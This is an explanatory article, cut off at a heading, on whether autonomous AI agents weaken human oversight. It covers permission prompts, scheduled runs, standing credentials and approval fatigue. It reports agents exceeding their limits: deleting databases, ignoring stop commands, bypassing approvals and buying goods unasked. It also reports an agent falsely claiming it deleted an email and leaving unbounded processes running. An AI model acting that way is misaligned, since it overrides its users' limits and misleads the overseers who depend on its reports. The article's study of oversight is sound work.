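# Do autonomous AI agents change how much human oversight is exercised in practice?

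## What human oversight of an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending messages. Because it can act without a person carrying out each step, the people responsible for it have to decide how much of its activity to check, and when. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which one or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. Both monitoring and intervening become harder as agents take over routine work, some of which runs on a schedule, with logins that stay valid between runs and nobody at the screen.

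### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot delete a file or send an email by itself, so a second program, often called the harness, carries out such actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

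Anthropic's developer documentation page *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in a login file. In the first round, the model calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness returns three failures. In the second, it reads two files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which all pass. The model then reports the fix in a sentence, and the loop ends. All three rounds of tool use followed from one sentence by the user. A larger task can involve dozens of tool calls, and the software does not limit rounds or spending unless the developer sets a limit.

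Bolin points out that the main output of a coding agent is often the code it has written or changed on the user's machine. Someone who reads only the closing message sees the agent's own description of its work without seeing the work itself.

The harness can also pause before it carries out a tool call, and much of the argument about oversight concerns what happens in that pause. The harness may show a permission prompt, which is a request for a person to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. It may auto-approve, which means the agent acts without asking a person about each action. Or it may hand the decision to an automated check, a program (often an AI model) that allows or blocks the action in place of a person. According to Anthropic, when an action is refused, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that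 it could not proceed.

### Four points at which a person can step in

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and turns down minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Its owner can exercise control at four points.

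She might **set limits beforehand**, such as forbidding replies to journalists, keeping the agent out of the folder of unpublished results, and telling it to pass on anything about personnel. The model may not follow an instruction. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes, one of 695 publicly reported incidents that *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies. Restricting access is a stronger limit, because an agent that has no route to a folder cannot leak it, whatever the model produces. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* similarly distinguishes supervising what an agent does from limiting what it is able to do.

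It is debatable whether setting limits counts as oversight, since nobody is monitoring anything at that moment. Baum and colleagues argue that it does, drawing on Sheridan's theory of supervisory control. In that theory, developed for people who supervise automated machinery, the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes, and learns from the outcome. Closely monitoring an agent that handles dozens of items an hour would defeat the purpose of using one, so on their account the supervisor concentrates on planning and teaching before the run and learning after it. The argument depends heavily on that last step. If the research leader sets her rules in January and never looks at what the agent did under them, she has only configured a product. Setting limits seems to count as oversight only if a person later inspects the agent's work and revises the limits.

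**Approval of a plan or an action.** The owner may ask to see the agent's plan for clearing a backlog before it starts, or she may confirm each email before it goes out. A plan shows the purpose without the details, while a permission prompt shows one detail, often a line of code, with little of the purpose. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, reported from its own usage data in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. This doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands and a plan gives a reader more to disagree with.

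Approval also has to come before the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control over the outcome.

**Watching and interrupting.** The agent works without asking for permission, and the owner watches it and stops it when it goes wrong. This requires her to be present and react quickly, and the stop button has to work. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent running in the editor Cursor that deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for the owner to stop it. They also describe an agent built on OpenClaw that began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

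**After-the-fact review.** The owner reviews the agent's work once it is done, for example by reading the sent folder in the evening or going through the log of tool calls. By then a tactless reply has reached its recipient. Software teams can reduce this problem by having the agent submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code base that somebody normally reviews before the team accepts it. A review can therefore come after the agent's work but before any harm, if the workflow leaves time between the agent finishing and its work taking effect.

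*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) divides oversight in a similar way, into a priori control, co-planning, real-time monitoring and post hoc review. The division is based on interviews with 17 developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The main difference is that co-planning means working out a plan with the agent, whereas the second form here also includes yes-or-no permission prompts.

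### Two meanings of "own initiative"

People say that an agent acted on its own initiative when they mean either of two quite separate things.

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts agent runs by what triggers them. Many start when a user types a request, while others start from an event or a schedule "with no human in real time". Anthropic's example is an agent that checks a feedback channel every hour for bug reports and fixes what it finds. Somebody wrote the instruction and switched the schedule on, perhaps months ago, so such a run is unprompted only in the narrow sense that nobody asked for that particular run at that hour on that input.

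The other meaning is an action that goes beyond the request. Wang and colleagues include the case of a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives workplace examples that it labels "overeager". A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel copies of a code base, and it set about deleting the ones on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it without checking whose it was. In both cases the agent went past what the user had authorised because it was trying to finish the task, not because it had a purpose of its own.

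A scheduled agent may follow its instructions exactly every night for a year, and an agent may overstep them while its user is present. Wang and colleagues found 261 incidents in which a system went beyond what the user had delegated, and 170 of these happened at low autonomy, with the user involved at each step. The counts show that a user's presence does not always prevent overreach, but they don't give a rate for agents in general, because they reflect what journalists and others reported and the low-autonomy group includes chatbots and image tools.

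Each kind of initiative weakens a different part of oversight. When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer a permission prompt or press stop. The limits and the plan do not cover an unrequested action, because whoever wrote them did not think of it.

### Oversight on paper and oversight in practice

Organisations usually describe their oversight in terms of roles and rules. The principle on human oversight in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is a careful example. It accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and it calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action, along with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. A company could adopt this wording in full without anyone actually reviewing the batched actions.

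Practised oversight is the checking that people actually do of an agent's actions, as opposed to the checking that a policy requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse problem, an illusion of control in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to prevent it.

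A rule can also fail without anybody neglecting it. Amazon required two people to approve changes to its live systems, but this requirement did not constrain the account of its agent, Kiro. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the approval step and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

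### A way to measure it

Comparing such different arrangements takes a common yardstick. The one below is this reference's own device, a piece of bookkeeping and not an established metric:

*share of harmful actions that a person catches in time = coverage × detection rate × share of detected actions that people can still stop or undo*

Coverage is the share of an agent's harmful actions that a person reviews, before or after they happen. The detection rate is the share of those reviewed harmful actions that the reviewer recognises as harmful. The last factor is whether the reviewer recognises the harm early enough to do something about it. Gaube and colleagues describe factors similar to the last two, writing that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work.

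Suppose a firm's agent pays supplier invoices, and 100 of the payments it proposes in a year are wrong. A clerk must approve every payment in advance, so coverage is 100%. The clerk sees hundreds of near-identical prompts a day and recognises only 10% of the wrong payments. Every refusal stops the payment. The firm therefore catches 10 of the 100 wrong payments (100 × 1.0 × 0.1 × 1.0), although it can truthfully tell an auditor that every payment requires human approval.

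Now suppose the firm drops the prompts, and the clerk instead spends each morning reviewing the previous day's larger payments. These include half of the bad ones, and the clerk, who has time to compare invoice and contract, recognises 80% of those. If the bank can recall half of the transfers, the firm catches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 in 100 bad payments. That is twice as many as with the prompts, even though coverage has halved. If the bank can recall only one transfer in ten, the firm catches 4 in 100, which is fewer than with the prompts.

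The factors also affect one another. More prompts raise coverage but may lower detection, because people who see many similar requests pay less attention to each, an effect known as approval fatigue. The measure does not account for severity, so a misdirected $50 counts the same as a misdirected $5 million. It measures only what people catch, so limits and automated checks affect it indirectly, by changing how many harmful actions remain for a person to find. An approval rate alone, such as the 97% above, does not give any of the three factors, because it does not show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

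There are three competing views on how agents affect these quantities. The first, which Mitchell and colleagues defend, is that agents weaken human oversight because working with them reduces the attention and skill that an overseer needs. The second is that oversight is changing form as people stop approving individual actions and start monitoring. Anthropic reports that experienced users of Claude Code auto-approve about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. The third, which Anthropic now applies in its products, is that automated checks should replace most human approvals because they catch more dangerous actions than people clicking through prompts.

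## What a person still reviews when an agent runs on a schedule

The owner of an agent that runs unattended does almost all of her checking when she sets up the run and when she reads about it afterward. How much she checks depends on product details that look minor, such as which services the agent can use by default and what a status label means. Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks are a good example because Anthropic documents these details closely. The documentation shows how Anthropic, which sells the product, intends it to work, but not what owners actually read.

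### Setting up the task

A scheduled task is a saved combination of a prompt, one or more repositories (shared folders of code with their history), and connectors (links to services such as Slack or an issue tracker). Anthropic normally runs the task on its own cloud servers, so it can run while the owner's laptop is closed.

The owner writes the prompt once, and the model receives the same text at every run. Anthropic advises her to spell out what the agent should do and what success looks like, since she won't be there to answer questions. The saved prompt is the model's assignment, but it carries less authority than something she types live. A trigger shows only that somebody with access to the account stored the text earlier, so Anthropic says it "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run". For example, if the owner wrote in January that the agent may delete old branches,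 she has not consented to a particular deletion in June.

A run can start on a schedule (at most once an hour), when another program sends a web request, or when something happens in a repository, such as somebody opening a pull request. The owner knows when scheduled runs happen, but other people and programs determine how often the other two triggers start a run and what the agent works on. For example, a monitoring tool can send the agent the text of an alert that the owner has never seen. Anthropic labels such text as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to.

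The owner also chooses what the agent can reach, though the default settings determine much of this. A new task includes every connector on her account except those she removes, and the agent can both read from and write to the connected services. These may include a calendar she connected a year ago for an unrelated purpose. The default settings restrict which internet addresses a run can contact, but the restriction doesn't apply to connectors, whose traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

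Anthropic has loosened its default limit on where an agent can put its changes. According to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation, an agent could add changes only to branches whose names began with "claude/", unless the owner turned on unrestricted access for that repository. According to the November version, the agent uses those branches unless the saved prompt directs it elsewhere. That version refers owners who want a firm limit to the branch protection rules on GitHub, which hosts the code. When the agent runs on Anthropic's cloud, GitHub applies those rules based on the owner's access, so the agent can bypass any rule that the owner can.

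### Permission prompts during a run

The July documentation described a run with "no permission-mode picker and no approval prompts", in which the agent could use every tool from an included connector, including those that write, without asking permission.

The November version still doesn't let the owner choose a permission mode when she creates the task, but it no longer rules out permission prompts. A new session on Anthropic's cloud starts in auto mode, where an automated check, the classifier, decides on actions that would otherwise wait for a person. Some runs still stop for an answer because an "ask rule" marks certain actions as always needing a person's decision. A single block doesn't end the run, but once blocks reach a set threshold, a permission prompt appears and stays until someone answers it. If auto mode is unavailable, for instance because the organisation has turned it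 off, the run keeps the permission mode it launched in. The product may have changed since the earlier version, or its description may have, or both.

The owner has to open the run to answer a waiting prompt. If the prompt appears at 2 a.m. and she starts work at nine, the job is paused for seven hours, which is inconvenient but safe. The more important limitation is that she sees only the actions that she or her organisation singled out in advance and those that the classifier has repeatedly refused. If a harmful action matches no rule and the classifier allows it, she does not see it during the run.

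### What the owner finds in the morning

Anything the agent does through the owner's accounts appears under her name. Commits (saved changes to the code) and pull requests carry her GitHub username, and Slack messages come from her account. A colleague who gets a message can't tell from the name whether she or the agent wrote it.

The task's page lists past runs, which the owner can filter by Succeeded, Failed or Cancelled. "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Blocked network requests, missing tools and work that the agent couldn't complete appear only in the transcript. If a nightly job is meant to copy support requests into an issue tracker and the connection to the tracker has been broken for a week, the list may still show seven successes. The July documentation contained the same warning about its green status mark, so this behavior is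 long-standing and deliberate.

To find out why last night's run did nothing, the owner can read the transcript, or she can ask Claude to read the log and explain. Asking is quicker, but she then relies on one model session's account of what another session did.

Reviewing finished runs can also miss work that never started. GitHub events above an hourly cap don't trigger a run. If the owner's GitHub connection expires, the task skips its runs for up to 72 hours and then turns itself off.

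What the task produces determines whether a morning review can still prevent anything. In one of Anthropic's suggested uses, an alert triggers the agent to investigate and open a draft pull request, which the engineer on call reviews and can reject before the fix is merged. In another, the agent labels new issues overnight, assigns them to people and posts a summary in Slack, so the team learns about the assignments after they have been made.

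### Two different defaults at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* (November 2026 version) describes a comparable feature, in which a task can start at a set time or in response to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. Depending on the permissions in force, an action that sends a message or changes outside data may require approval, in which case the task pauses until the user reviews it. The user therefore reviews at least some of the actions that affect other people before the agent takes them, but tasks can stall while they wait for approval.

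OpenAI chose nearly the opposite for Codex, its coding agent. According to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Automations*, scheduled Codex runs use an approval policy of "never" wherever the organisation allows it. A sandbox limits the agent instead, by restricting which files and network connections it can use. Both approaches are technically possible, and a plausible reason for the difference is that programmers can usually reverse a change to code, while nobody can unsend an email.

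In Codex, a person reviews scheduled runs through an inbox. An introductory guide from April, OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), says that Codex will do the work and "surface the result for you to review". Runs with findings go to a section called Triage, while runs with nothing to report go straight to the archive. The owner can change the filter to show every run, but by default she sees only the runs the agent judged worth reporting. If the agent misses a problem, the run she most needs to see may be in the archive. OpenAI recommends testing the instructions by hand first and reviewing the first few outputs.

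Sometimes a schedule starts without anyone deciding to start it. OpenAI says that connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may automatically create a weekly finances task, and its help page includes instructions for turning the task off.

### Access that outlasts the decision to grant it

A nightly job runs without its owner logging in, so it needs standing credentials, such as keys, tokens or account logins that stay valid between runs. The owner grants access once, based on conditions at the time. Suppose an engineer connects an agent to a customer database in March so that it can write a weekly sales report. In May the firm adds medical information to the same database, and in June the engineer changes teams. The login still works and every query is technically authorised, but nobody decided that this agent should read medical records. Permission prompts would have given someone repeated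 chances to notice the change.

Two specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used security guidance, examine the underlying habits in a post titled *Back to the Future*. They draw on public comments and conversations with industry, so the post is informed expert opinion and doesn't measure how common each habit is. They think most of these problems are decades old and expect agents to make them worse.

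Anyone who holds a long-lived key, such as an API key or a bearer token, can use it without proving who they are. People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The web-request trigger in Claude Code also uses a bearer token, but Anthropic limits each token to starting a single task, so a thief could start that task but couldn't use the token to take over the account.

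Broad access is a problem even if nobody steals anything. An agent with a general instruction may try several routes to its goal, and NIST warns that it may use unexpected tools or data, or find forgotten credentials that extend its access. A human employee with the same access might never use most of it. This matters for scheduled tasks because they include every connector by default.

Letting agents use a person's own login makes it harder to review afterward who did what. Security specialists want non-repudiation, meaning that a person who did something cannot credibly deny it later, and shared logins undermine this. If a log shows that Alice deleted a folder at 11 p.m., when she was working late and two of her scheduled tasks were running, it doesn't show whether she or one of the tasks deleted it. The task's transcript might, but Claude Code's scheduled tasks belong to her individual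 account and are not shared with teammates, so a colleague investigating the deletion could wrongly suspect her and would have no transcript to check.

An agent's actions are harder to review when several people share the agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes agents that a whole team can use. The builder can have each user sign in separately or give the agent one connection that everybody uses, which is required for agents that work in Slack. OpenAI warns that if the builder sets up the shared connection with a personal account, other people may be able to trigger actions through it. The log would then name the account's owner, who neither made the request nor knew about it. OpenAI recommends using a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Actions that write to other apps are set to "Always ask" by default, though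 builders can often change this to "Never ask".

NIST wants agents to have their own identities, with short-lived and narrowly limited credentials. It advises against relying heavily on a person to approve each action, because of approval fatigue.

### What happened when researchers left agents running

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is a rare close study of agents that ran around the clock. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers interacted with a handful of agents, often trying to break them. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and command-line access to their own virtual machines. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives an agent two ways to act without a new request.

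A heartbeat wakes the agent at a fixed interval, every 30 minutes by default, and prompts it to go through a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with a set phrase, which OpenClaw hides from the owner. A scheduled job, or cron job, runs at a particular time, for example to prepare a briefing at seven each morning.

Both mechanisms were buggy. Scheduled tasks "frequently failed to fire", though the researchers give no count, and an upgrade on 10 February fixed only some of the problems. As a result, most of the seemingly autonomous actions still involved a person, who noticed that something hadn't happened, restarted a job, or messaged the agent to check its email. The agents also rarely planned their own follow-up work. They tended to ask for detailed instructions, even after the upgrade and when their owners had told them to act autonomously.

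People stayed involved because the software was unreliable, and a better scheduler would remove that reason, so their involvement shouldn't reassure anyone about oversight. They noticed when work was missing, which takes a different skill from recognising harmful work. Even missing work is hard to spot when the agent sends no message after a successful check. At the default interval an agent runs 48 times a day, and an owner who hears nothing can't tell whether it found everything in order each time or never ran.

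The agents sometimes created unattended work that nobody had asked for. One researcher, who was trying to cause loops, asked an agent called Ash to record the time of its last check in a file and watch whether the file went stale. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that resources would be wasted and the processes would be hard to stop, but it left the existing ones running. Another agent, Flux, set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. In an easier version of the test, however, Ash had watched for changes for about three minutes, found none and stopped.

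OpenClaw agents can edit their own instruction files, including the heartbeat checklist, so a month later an agent may no longer be following the instructions its owner reviewed at the start. An agent's report can also be wrong. Ash told a researcher that it had deleted a confidential email when it had only reset its own local mail program, and its owner could still see the message on the provider's website. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do.

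### Counting what a person sees

Suppose Dana, who runs customer support at a small software firm, wants an agent to sort new requests. The task takes 60 actions, each of which edits a file, runs a command or reaches the network. Claude Code in Manual mode stops and asks before most actions of these kinds, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, so assume it asks about all 60. Dana tries the task once at her desk and answers 60 prompts. Satisfied, she schedules it to run every night for 30 nights. She reads a summary each morning and opens five full transcripts over the month.

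| | One run at her desk | 30 nightly runs |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent takes | 60 | 1,800 |
| What Dana reviews before the run | Her own request | The saved prompt and the access settings, once |
| Actions she sees during the run, before they happen | 60 | 0, unless a run stops to ask |
| What she sees afterwards | The result | 30 summaries, and 300 actions in five transcripts |
| Actions she never sees individually | 0 | 1,500 |

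If harmful actions fall evenly across the month and Dana reads all five transcripts in full, she covers 300 out of 1,800, or about 17%. The summaries raise that share only if the agent mentions the harmful action in them, and it may not if it hasn't recognised the action as harmful.

Dana's chance of finding a mistake depends heavily on how often the agent makes it. If the agent makes the same error every night, the first transcript she opens will contain it. If the error occurs on only one night and she picks five of the 30 transcripts at random, she has a 17% chance of finding it. If it occurs on three nights, her chance of seeing it at least once is about 43%. Reading a few transcripts is therefore a reasonable way to find a badly written instruction, but it will probably miss a rare accident.

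Which nights she reviews also matters. If she reads only the first five transcripts, she'll miss anything that goes wrong from the sixth night on, such as a change in the format of the requests. If she reads every sixth transcript, a new recurring error can run for at most six nights before it appears in one she reads.

This doesn't settle whether Dana catches less when the agent runs on a schedule. The invoice example earlier used invented detection rates of 10% for someone working through a stream of prompts and 80% for someone reading with time and context. At those rates, prompts on all 1,800 actions would catch 10% of the harmful ones before they happened. Reading five transcripts would reveal 80% of the 17% they cover, or about 13% of the harmful actions, after they happened. To match the prompts, Dana would have to be able to undo at least three-quarters of the harmful actions she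 finds. That is probably easy for labels on support requests, but it isn't for replies to customers. The comparison also favors the prompts, because it assumes Dana would stay up every night to answer them.

### How common such runs are

Direct counts of scheduled or event-triggered runs are hard to find. The closest large survey covers what managers say their systems can do. The research firm Vanson Bourne surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue across North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). Between 54% and 59%, depending on the type of AI, said the systems their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes without human approval. Pogorelec does not name the survey's sponsor, but the only executive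 quoted is the head of Avanade, a consultancy that sells AI services.

These figures are too broad to measure unattended agent runs. The highest, 59%, is for chatbots and virtual agents, and the categories also include predictive analytics and older process automation, which companies have run without supervision for years. Respondents also reported what they believe about their own teams, and a system that can act without review may seldom do so. In a result more relevant to standing credentials, the same survey found that 25% of companies that had deployed or scaled AI quickly reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions.

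Usage data from the companies that run the models would be better evidence. The widest set covers agent activity from thousands of customers who build on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic analyses it one tool call at a time and can't reconstruct the longer sequences those calls belong to. A call from a session that someone is watching may therefore look the same as one from a scheduled job that runs unattended. Anthropic can follow whole workflows in Claude Code, its own product.

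Product limits give some idea of the scale that companies are prepared for. OpenAI lets one user's event-triggered ChatGPT tasks run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. Someone who spent two minutes reviewing each of those 720 runs would need 24 hours. Most users' tasks probably run far less often.

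## The case that agents weaken human oversight

A person doesn't have time to review 720 runs a day. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents also makes people worse at reviewing them, that "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, the share of problems a firm's reviewers catch can fall for years even if they review every run.

### The argument in steps

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new experiment. To illustrate their argument, suppose an engineer who has changed a company's payments database by hand for ten years now approves changes that an agent writes and runs.

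1. She has two jobs at once. She wants the change finished, and she has to guard against a bad one. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than she can read them, and most are fine, so she begins to approve out of habit.
2. Since she no longer makes the changes herself, she loses track of the state of the database, such as which tables have moved and why. Researchers who study people and machines use the term situation awareness for this knowledge of what is going on.
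3. Her skill fades for lack of practice. A newer colleague who has only ever approved the agent's changes never acquires it.
4. She falls back on easier signs. If the explanation reads well and the tests pass, she takes the change to be right.
5. The agent's developer counts her approvals as evidence of good work and trains later versions on them. Those versions get better at winning approval from people who aren't looking closely.

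This does no damage on ordinary days, because the agent's changes are fine. It matters when something unusual goes wrong, because such problems require the most knowledge from the person overseeing the agent and, on this argument, she is now least prepared for them.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives much the same account, which it calls "oversight saturation". It adds that the volume of activity compounds with the number of agents, and that the decline can go on long before any particular failure gets through. It too relies on earlier studies, so it restates the view without adding new evidence.

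When an agent runs unattended, no stream of prompts tires anyone out, but its owner can still lose awareness and skill.

### Attention under repeated prompts

Companies that sell agents acknowledge that people stop reading permission prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US government consulted them. Companies have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products, though Anthropic also offers an automated check as the alternative to prompts. The same document describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

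The largest sample comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded how users responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malware and phishing. For warnings about a site's certificate, the file that proves its identity, they clicked through about a third in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, whereas a harmless but badly set up site can easily trigger a certificate warning. So users heeded many of the warnings, and were most careful where false alarms were rare.

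Akhawe and Felt did find signs of fatigue. Chrome users dismissed the most common certificate error fastest. About half of their clicks came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the much rarer expired-certificate warning. Technical knowledge did not clearly protect users. Linux users clicked through 59% of Firefox's certificate warnings and Windows users 33%, although Linux users were slightly more cautious in Chrome. Some Linux users may have been right to proceed, since an expert can recognise a false alarm.

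A permission prompt is more like Chrome's certificate warning than a malware warning, because most prompts are presumably false alarms and many repeat. In 2013, Chrome also showed the certificate warning again on every visit to a site, because it did not remember the user's earlier decision.

Repetition was also linked to lower acceptance of reminders in medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and another 10% less likely for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that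 repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference.

Clinicians' response to six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, although simple habituation would predict a decline. An earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite did find one, with responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials falling from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues' data are observational, and many of the rejected alerts deserved rejection. Still, the data suggest that too many prompts and too little information in each do more harm than a heavy workload. A developer could change both the number of prompts and the information in them.

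Hospital research suggests the same thing, though less precisely. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* includes 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. Staff sometimes ignored alarms or turned them off. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Permission prompts also often appear while the user is doing something else, and approving one, like overriding a drug alert, lets a planned action go ahead.

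Besides answering an agent's prompts, people can oversee it by watching it work, but they can become complacent, which roughly means that they stop monitoring a machine that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention, as they normally do when someone uses an agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked.

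This is the best-supported part of the argument, though most of the numbers come from browsers and clinics. The size of the effect for agents must depend on how many prompts are unnecessary. Advocates of automated checks also say that people reviewing an agent's actions detect fewer problems as a session goes on.

### Losing track of what the system is doing

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem, based on process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Its central irony is that designers automate a task because people are unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. An operator who controls a plant by hand maintains a mental picture of its current state. Bainbridge noted that operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has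 to step in suddenly lacks that picture and acts on minimal information.

Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she also wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which little happens. Managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Clicking "approve" without noticing what is being approved is, if anything, easier. The half-hour figure probably doesn't transfer to agents, because overseeing them involves interpreting text rather than watching a dial that hardly moves.

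In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people carry out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in place of a human specialist. When the system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought people most likely lost awareness because they were passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out. How much control people kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

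That result is about taking over after an obvious failure. An agent's owner usually has to notice the failure first, which is harder. Endsley and Kiris measured decision time, so their experiment is better evidence that she will be slow to repair the damage than that she will overlook it.

People see less of an agent's work as it gains autonomy. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes six levels of autonomy for coding agents. A person approves individual commands or risky steps when a supervised agent uses tools, the finished result when the agent is autonomous, and only the policies and exceptions when it is self-directed. If Endsley and Kiris are right about passive processing, people should understand the code less well at each successive level.

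In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 people built a web version of a tic-tac-toe variant, some with an agent that edited their code directly and others with a chatbot that gave only general help with syntax. Everyone then answered questions about their own code and had to extend it without the agent. The paper concludes that today's coding agents harm understanding. Among the agent users, novices handed in code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less well, so a manager who looked only at the code could not tell who would be able to repair it. The experiment compared agents with a chatbot on one small project, so it shows people failing to build an understanding of new code, but not experienced people losing knowledge they already had.

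### Skills that fade or never form

Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and that people can retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. An operator who has spent years monitoring may therefore be inexperienced when she has to take over. Some people at the time also worried that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never have had that practice. The experienced engineer and her newer colleague are in the same position with an agent, except that the skill at stake is judgement about code rather than manual control of a plant.

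As recent evidence of lost skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues, conducted at several centres, on the risk that endoscopists lose skill after working with AI in colonoscopies. Its subject is close to the claim because finding abnormalities is a form of error detection, but an observational study can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same period. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who used a language model to write essays showed reduced brain connectivity. This is much weaker support, because connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches mistakes and the participants weren't overseeing an agent.

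The evidence that using agents erodes people's skills is mostly testimony. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." A proper test would measure how many planted errors the same people find before and after months of using agents, and compare them with a similar group who kept working by hand.

### What people go by instead

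A reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to check the substance of an agent's work can still look for signs of quality. Mitchell and colleagues point to developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. Both habits are usually sensible, but they fail when an agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the mistake.

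Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent set up to produce correct code, code with a visible failure, or code that passed the automated checks but had a silent defect. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and were highly confident when they did. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

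This is direct evidence about agents, and it supports the claim that people rely on surface signs. It doesn't show that using agents made these people worse at finding defects, because no participant worked without one.

Several of the people interviewed had *chosen* to check less, which is a further difficulty for Mitchell and colleagues. One said they would not directly use an AI's output for high-value work but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. Another blamed careless use on a lack of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had been checking less, as when a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". Someone who skims unimportant work on purpose can still read closely when it counts. The claim that oversight degrades the overseer holds only if people become unable to check or stop noticing that they aren't checking. Most studies of agents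 so far cannot distinguish this from a sensible decision to save effort.

### The feedback loop through training

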